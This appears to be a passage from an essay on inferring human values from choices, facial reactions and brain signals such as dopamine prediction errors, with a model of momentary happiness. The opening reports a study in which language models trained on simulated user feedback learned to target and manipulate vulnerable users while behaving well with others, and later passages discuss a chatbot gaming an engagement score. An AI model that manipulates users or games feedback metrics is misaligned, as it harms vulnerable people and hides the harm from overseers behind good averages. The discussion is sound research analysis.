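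Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive tactics. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

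This would barely change company-wide averages. If manipulation raised approval among the vulnerable 2 percent of users from 50 to 90 percent, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, which would look like a modest improvement. The experiment used simulated users, so it shows what training on feedback can teach a model, but not how often the manipulation would work on real people.

### Reactions as evidence and as a target

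A natural reply is that a machine should use reactions to estimate what people value, and should never try to produce the reactions themselves. Cui and colleagues' taxi already works this way, using people's facial expressions to work out which objects are worth picking up and then driving to collect them. Cui and colleagues also mention an earlier system that chose behaviour likely to make people smile. In the taxi game, where smiles were only weakly related to reward, such a system might have learned to crash in ways that amused people.

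A machine rewarded for getting good reactions has reason to act differently from one that uses reactions to learn what people want. The earlier waiter could be 88 percent sure of a customer's taste after an honest smile or grimace. If a joke would make every customer smile, a waiter who is paid per smile should tell it. But a waiter who wants to bring the right drink should keep quiet, because a smile after the joke would be no evidence of whether the customer likes the tea.

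This works only if the waiter knows that jokes cause smiles. A waiter who doesn't will misread the smile, like the observer who didn't realise that a polite guest always smiles. Similarly, a chatbot company would need a response link that included every way its chatbot can influence a reaction. Han and colleagues found the farewells by reading responses and counting words, which they say does not scale and misses subtler changes.

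If a machine stops updating its estimate of a person's values and pursues that estimate as hard as it can, it will exploit the estimate's errors, just as Meta's chatbot exploited the errors in the love score. The taxi was fairly safe because it considered only six rankings, kept updating them and could do little except drive. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response is also very helpful, which would block the repeated farewells but would not correct any flaw that both scores share.

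Armstrong and Mindermann's own analysis shows that the reply is weakest against the second failure. They imagine a machine that can either leave a rational person alone or rewire them to pursue a different reward function. It assigns a very high probability to the person's original values still counting after the rewiring, and a small probability to the new values counting instead.

Suppose the person can achieve 10 units of value by their own standards. The machine could give them new values that are easy to satisfy and would yield 100 units, while their new life would still be worth 9.5 by the old standards. If the machine is 99 percent sure that the old values count, rewiring the person has an expected value of

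0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4

which is more than 10. The machine therefore rewires them, although it is not trying to produce any emotion and is nearly certain that the new values don't count. If the person is less than fully rational, the machine has a further reason to interfere, because it could make them better at pursuing the values they already have.

One could require the machine to judge every outcome by the values the person had before it intervened. In this example, rewiring would be worth 9.5 and the machine would leave the person alone. But the rule would also count against a teacher whose pupil comes to love music, if the pupil's old values favoured spending the time on football. It would still permit rewiring that made someone more rational. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, the grounds on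 which most people would object to rewiring.

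## Whether brain signals reveal reward directly

The impossibility result covers all outward behaviour, including facial expressions, ratings and hearts on messages, but not what happens inside a person's head. If an observer could find where the brain registers that something is good, they might learn a person's values without guessing how the person turns values into actions or expressions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's two poker programs modelling Alice show how brain signals could reveal reward and how they could fail to. In one program, Alice calls because her cards make a win likely, and in the other because Bob's behaviour makes a loss likely. A reader can tell from the code which Alice wants the money, but only if the variable names mean what they seem to mean.

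The second program turns Bob's behaviour into a number, x, and calls if x is below 0.5. If x is Alice's chance of winning, she is calling in order to lose. But suppose Alice thinks confident players are usually bluffing, and x is her estimate of the chance that Bob has a strong hand. Then she is calling because she expects to win. The two cases differ only in the name of one variable, and neurons have no labels showing what they represent.

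The symbol grounding problem is the problem of working out what the symbols inside a system stand for. We can often identify beliefs by comparing the symbols with events in the outside world. If x is usually low in hands that Alice goes on to lose, it is probably her estimate of her chances of winning. This assumes that her estimates are roughly accurate, which is a mild assumption. Preferences are harder to check, because the outcome of a hand doesn't show what Alice wanted.

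### Three levels of access

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers only its policy. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the policy, including its parts and how information flows between them. This is like being able to run a program step by step when all the names in its code have been replaced with random strings. Structured white-box knowledge adds the role of each part, for instance that one holds beliefs, another holds preferences and a third selects actions.

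Many algorithms produce the same policy, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. A perfect brain scanner would give us the algorithm, but we would still have to label its parts. Suppose two modules both receive observations and send signals to a third, which selects actions. We could call the first module "beliefs" and the second "preferences", or the other way round. We could also say that the first two only carry signals and that all the processing happens in the third, which is the indifferent planner again.

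Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for choosing between algorithms but not between labels. To choose labels, we have to say more about what preferences are like. He suggests assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that sudden changes in them accompany personal crises, and that a red face and shouting indicate anger. The last assumption is a response link, so we may need emotional expressions to label what we find in the brain, even though we looked there to avoid interpreting them.

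How many such assumptions we need depends on how the brain is organised. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples are enough. We tell a machine that anchoring is a bias, that people are at least weakly rational and that they often overlook options they have never seen, and it works out the boundaries between preferences, beliefs and biases. In his pessimistic scenario, the three are too mixed together for a few examples to separate them. Racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control seem very different from anchoring and from one another, and some biases may resemble preferences more than other biases.

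One commenter suggested reducing the number of labels by comparing what people do with what they approve of. If both reflect the same preferences, any difference must come from bias. This could expose some racial bias, which people often show in their actions but reject when asked. But as with choices and regret, the comparison can't show which of the two is biased. It also misses any bias that affects both.

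Another commenter doubted that there is anything to label. A robot's program might contain quantities a, b, c and d, and its preferences might be some function of all four that the program never calculates. Then the preferences would exist only in an onlooker's description of the robot. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, though he thought they might seem a natural category once they were well defined.

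A third commenter was more hopeful, because separating preferences from everything else makes behaviour easier to describe. When two hockey teams change ends after the first period, each starts shooting at the other goal. An observer who knows that both teams want to score can describe this in a few words, while one with only a list of movements has to start again. Armstrong replied that the simplest way to divide up an agent probably won't isolate its preferences, but he accepted that it might and that the question was worth investigating empirically. The hockey example shows why a machine might find a concept of goals useful, but the machine could still infer the opposite goal, since "tries to score and plays well" and "tries to concede and plays terribly" describe the same match.

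### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to work out what is signaled by the release of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to communicate. An early theory held that dopamine was the brain's pleasure signal. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson challenged this by studying rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as healthy rats did.

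Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine contributes to wanting a reward but isn't necessary for liking it. In addiction, for example, a person may crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more. An observer who took dopamine activity as a measure of value would conclude that addicts greatly value the drug, while one who measured liking might conclude that they hardly value it at all. The experiments show that wanting and liking are separate processes, but not which one reveals what a person values. Sotala's affect theory gives tentative support for using liking.

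The researchers also had to identify liking, which they did from the rats' facial expressions. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. This is a sensible way to study pleasure in an animal that can't talk, but it means the researchers used an emotional expression to label the brain signal as liking.

Even a correctly labelled reward signal may leave out much of what a person values. In a discussion of AI systems modelled on the brain, one commenter said that heroin would strongly excite their reward system if they tried it, yet they don't want any. They argued that the aversion is stored in habits and plans formed over a lifetime, so anyone who examined only the reward circuitry would get their values wrong. The original poster replied that the same circuitry also evaluates the consequences people imagine, such as withdrawal and poverty, and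 so helps produce the aversion. If that is right, an observer would have to know what the person was thinking about when the signal occurred.

### Testing for a prediction error

Most neuroscientists now connect dopamine with reward prediction error, the difference between the reward someone receives and the reward they expected. The idea came partly from experiments on thirsty monkeys. Once a monkey had learned that a tone meant juice was coming, its dopamine response occurred when it heard the tone and no longer when it got the juice.

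Researchers often test this idea by building a detailed model of learning and checking whether brain activity correlates with the errors it predicts. But activity can correlate with a model's predictions for other reasons. Caplin and Dean, in *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning* (2007), instead state conditions that any signal of prediction error has to meet, however the person learns. They consider someone who receives a prize from a lottery with known odds:

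1. If one prize produces a stronger signal than another when both come from the same lottery, it must do so for every lottery that offers both.
2. If a prize produces a stronger signal when it comes from one lottery than from another, every other prize that both lotteries offer must do the same.
3. All fully expected prizes must produce the same signal.

Together with two technical conditions, these are enough to guarantee that some measure of reward explains the signal as a prediction error.

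In 2010, Caplin, Dean, Robb Rutledge and Paul Glimcher applied the tests to human brain scans. Activity in several areas passed, including the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine, but activity in the anterior insula failed. *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error* (Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues, 2012) used a scanner that records the brain's magnetic fields. It reports a signal that met the conditions reasonably well about a third of a second after people learned the result of a gamble.

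This is good evidence that parts of the brain carry something like a prediction error, and the researchers didn't have to assume that people choose well. But a signal that passes the tests gives only the order of the rewards, because a stretched or squeezed scale would fit the signal equally well. Caplin and Dean need further assumptions to compare the sizes of two differences in reward.

The tests also don't remove the negation symmetry. If a signal passes them, so does its negative, with the order of the rewards reversed. Caplin and Dean avoid this by assuming that a stronger response means a better surprise. What we know about thirsty monkeys supports that assumption, but it relies on our already knowing that they like juice.

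Finally, the reward that explains the signal need not be what the person values or pursues. Caplin and Dean link reward to choice through a separate condition, that people always choose the lottery with the highest reward. They call this the simplest case and think that dopamine is more likely to be one part of a larger process. If we impose the condition, we can't use the signal to find mistakes, because people always choose the option with the highest reward by that measure. If we drop it, we need another reason to think that the signal shows what people value.

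Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, worked out how much two monkeys valued different amounts of juice from their choices between gambles. The monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large, and their dopamine responses followed the value curve derived from these choices. This makes it more plausible that dopamine tracks subjective value and not just the quantity of juice. But deriving the curve this way requires assuming that the choices showed what the monkeys valued, so the match can't show whether those choices were mistakes.

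### An equation for happiness

Prediction errors also seem to affect how people feel. In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues asked 26 people to choose between certain amounts of money and gambles while lying in a brain scanner. After every two or three choices, participants rated how happy they were at that moment. The researchers modelled the ratings as

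Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

where the sums run over all the trials so far. CR is a certain reward that the person chose, EV is the average payout of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the difference between what the gamble paid and that average. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a reward from five trials ago had only about 8 percent of the effect of a new one.

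The equation explained 47 percent of the variation in a typical person's ratings. Participants began with £20 and finished with about £28.50 on average, but were no happier at the end than at the start. All three weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expectations. The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones. FORRT, which keeps an atlas of replications, lists a preregistered study from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results.

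If feelings follow the prediction error, a worse outcome can feel better than a better one. Suppose someone receives £10 when they expected £15, and on another day receives £4 when they expected £2. The first error is −5 and the second is +2, so the smaller sum feels better. An observer who judged the outcomes by these feelings would wrongly conclude that the person prefers £4 to £10.

The full equation gives a less clear result, because high expectations also make people happier before the result arrives. The £10 contributes 15w₂ − 5w₃ and the £4 contributes 2w₂ + 2w₃, so the £4 still feels better if w₂ is less than about 54 percent of w₃. If w₃ is 1 and w₂ is 0.4, the £10 contributes 1 and the £4 contributes 2.8. If w₂ is 0.7 instead, they contribute 5.5 and 3.4, and the £10 correctly ranks higher again.

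Rutledge and colleagues give an example of how someone could exploit this. Suppose an airline announces a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay, then announces that the delay will be one hour. The model predicts that the average passenger will end up happier than if nothing had happened, so someone who measured only passengers' moods might recommend delaying more flights.

### Holding expectations fixed

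An observer who knows what people expected can correct for it by adding the expectation back to the error. In the money example, 15 − 5 gives 10 and 2 + 2 gives 4. This is easy with money, but in most of life we would need to know how much the person valued what they expected, which is part of what we are trying to find out.

A coin toss avoids the difficulty. Suppose someone values a sword at 10 and an iPhone at 4, and the toss decides which they get. Their expectation before the toss is the same either way, so it cancels when we subtract one reaction from the other. This works even if they are wrong about the odds.

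| Chance of the sword, as the person believes | Expected value | Error if they get the sword | Error if they get the iPhone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| 90% | 9.4 | +0.6 | −5.4 | 6 |
| 10% | 4.6 | +5.4 | −0.6 | 6 |

This is an advantage over choices, because we can rank the gifts without assuming that the person is good at getting what they want. If they then press the button that makes the sword less likely, we have some reason to call it a mistake. We still need to assume that a positive error is good and that the signal responds to everything the person cares about.

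*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) casts doubt on the second assumption. In its experiment, 75 people bet on races between two cars. They could see how many points each car would earn them if it won, but had to learn from experience how likely it was to win. They took both into account when choosing. When the car less likely to win was the better bet overall, they chose it 61 percent of the time if the cars' chances of winning stayed fixed and 76 percent if those chances kept changing.

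Participants considered the size of the prize when choosing, but their happiness depended on whether their car had won and how surprising that was. Models that included the size of the prize predicted happiness less well. An observer who relied on happiness would therefore underestimate how much participants cared about larger prizes. Blain and Rutledge suggest that feelings respond to information that is useful for learning. The size of the prize was random in each race, so participants could learn nothing from it about the next race. However, the prizes were only points in a game, and people might feel differently if they could win something like a month's rent.

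Feelings can also respond to outcomes for other people. In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026), participants were happier when they or their partner received more. Their own rewards explained 16 to 20 percent of the variation in happiness, and their partner's explained 5 or 6 percent. An observer who calculated prediction errors only from a person's own winnings would miss the effect of the partner's rewards.

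### One brain area, several labels

It might help to look for brain activity that tracks the feeling itself instead of the events that cause it. In a study by Rutledge and colleagues, activity in the striatum while participants gambled predicted their later happiness ratings. When participants were asked how happy they were, activity in the right anterior insula rose with the happiness they reported, but activity in the striatum did not.

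However, activity in the anterior insula doesn't reliably show how pleasant an outcome is. In *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (2025), people received pleasant or unpleasant liquids with different probabilities. The area responded more strongly to either kind of liquid when the chance of getting it had been 50 percent than when it had been certain. It also responded more strongly when an uncertain liquid of either kind failed to arrive. In this experiment, strong activity was a sign that the outcome had been uncertain, whether it was good or bad. The same area can carry different information in different tasks, so an interpretation of its activity based on one experiment may be wrong in another.

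Signals from the rest of the body are easier to record, but they don't show prediction errors either. In *Psychophysiological Outcome Responses in Human Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, Liu, Linnell and Bach (2026) tested whether skin conductance, pupil size, heartbeat and breathing met two of Caplin and Dean's conditions. They combined eight earlier studies of 264 people who sometimes received electric shocks, and added a new study of 29 people in which the chance of a shock was 20, 50 or 80 percent. All four measures responded strongly to the shock, but none varied with its probability as a prediction error should.

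This may help us, because a signal that depends little on expectations could reflect the outcome itself more directly, and we wouldn't need to correct for them. But sweating and wide pupils also accompany excitement, so they wouldn't show whether the outcome was good or bad. The study used only painful shocks, so it couldn't test whether these measures distinguish pleasure from pain.

### Human reward functions as a target

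Even if we could read the brain's reward signals perfectly, we might not want a machine to maximise them. The philosopher Patrick Butlin examines the idea in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, using "reward function" in a narrower sense than Armstrong and Mindermann do. He means a person's innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad when learning what to value. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact are rewarding in this sense, and injury and illness are the opposite. Ice cream, books and particular friends don't count as rewards in this sense, because people have to learn to value them.

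Butlin argues for learning this function because it is fundamental, since people acquire their other values through it. A life with a lot of reward would probably also be a good one. It would include plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social rewards depend on real relationships, friends and family. It might also include knowledge and achievement, because some psychologists and computer scientists think people find progress in learning rewarding.

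He also gives three reasons for pessimism:

- **Reward comes from inside.** In standard reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent its reward. People's brains have to generate it, so a machine could provide a high-reward life by stimulating the brain directly.
- **Pleasure may not be the same as reward.** If it is, any very pleasant life counts as highly rewarding. This includes life in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many philosophers think such a life would not be good.
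- **People may not have one reward function.** The brain seems to use several systems to learn values, and they may use different reward functions. Reinforcement learning may also be the wrong model of how people learn and choose.

The case for optimism depends heavily on what produces social reward. If a convincing imitation of friendship is as rewarding as real friendship, a machine could provide the reward without a friend. Even with real people, Butlin's reward function doesn't include attachment to anyone in particular, so a machine that maximised it could replace someone's oldest friend with an equally rewarding stranger. Most people would object because of values they have learned.

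Butlin tests his proposal by asking whether a high-reward life would be good for the person, using a list of goods that philosophers have proposed, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. The test is reasonable, but it makes the list, rather than the brain, the final standard. It also changes the question slightly, because someone might not value everything that would be good for them.

### Whether brain data can bear on welfare

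The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer think it is a mistake to look for welfare in the brain. In their essay "The Case for Mindless Economics", they argue that economic theories are about choices and make no predictions about brain activity, so brain data can neither support nor refute them. In a passage quoted by Caplin and Dean, they say that expecting a theory to explain both choices and brain activity "places an unreasonable burden on economic theories". Economists and neuroscientists also use the same words differently. To an economist, risk aversion is a pattern of choices between gambles, while to a neuroscientist it involves fear and the parts of the brain associated with it.

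In the standard economics they defend, welfare is also defined by choice. Saying that someone is better off with tea than with coffee means that they would choose tea. A scan showing more pleasure after coffee would be irrelevant, because economists never claimed that people choose whatever gives them the most pleasure.

Caplin and Dean accept that there is a language gap but think careful theories can bridge it. Their conditions define reward through the brain activity it is supposed to explain, so an economist and a neuroscientist can test the same claim without agreeing on what "reward" means in general. This answers the complaint that such theories are impossible or hopelessly vague. It does not answer the point about welfare, because treating reward defined by dopamine activity as welfare still requires an assumption that connects the two.

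Gul and Pesendorfer make a similar assumption. They define welfare as whatever people choose, so nobody can choose badly, which amounts to assuming a rational planner. They may defend this definition as suited to the purposes of economics, and it may be all that economists need to predict prices. But it can't show that brain data are irrelevant to someone who asks whether people's choices serve their values, since it rules that question out. It also leaves gaps that matter to economists. Kőszegi and Rabin proved that even a rational person's choices don't show which set of options makes them happiest.

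Gul and Pesendorfer might accept a more modest use of brain data. Suppose the café customer asks for the drink at the top of the menu, and a scan shows a strong surprise response when tea arrives. If the scan is reliable, it suggests that the customer thought they had ordered something else. We can then see that the order is poor evidence of a taste for tea without knowing whether the surprise was pleasant or which drink the customer prefers.
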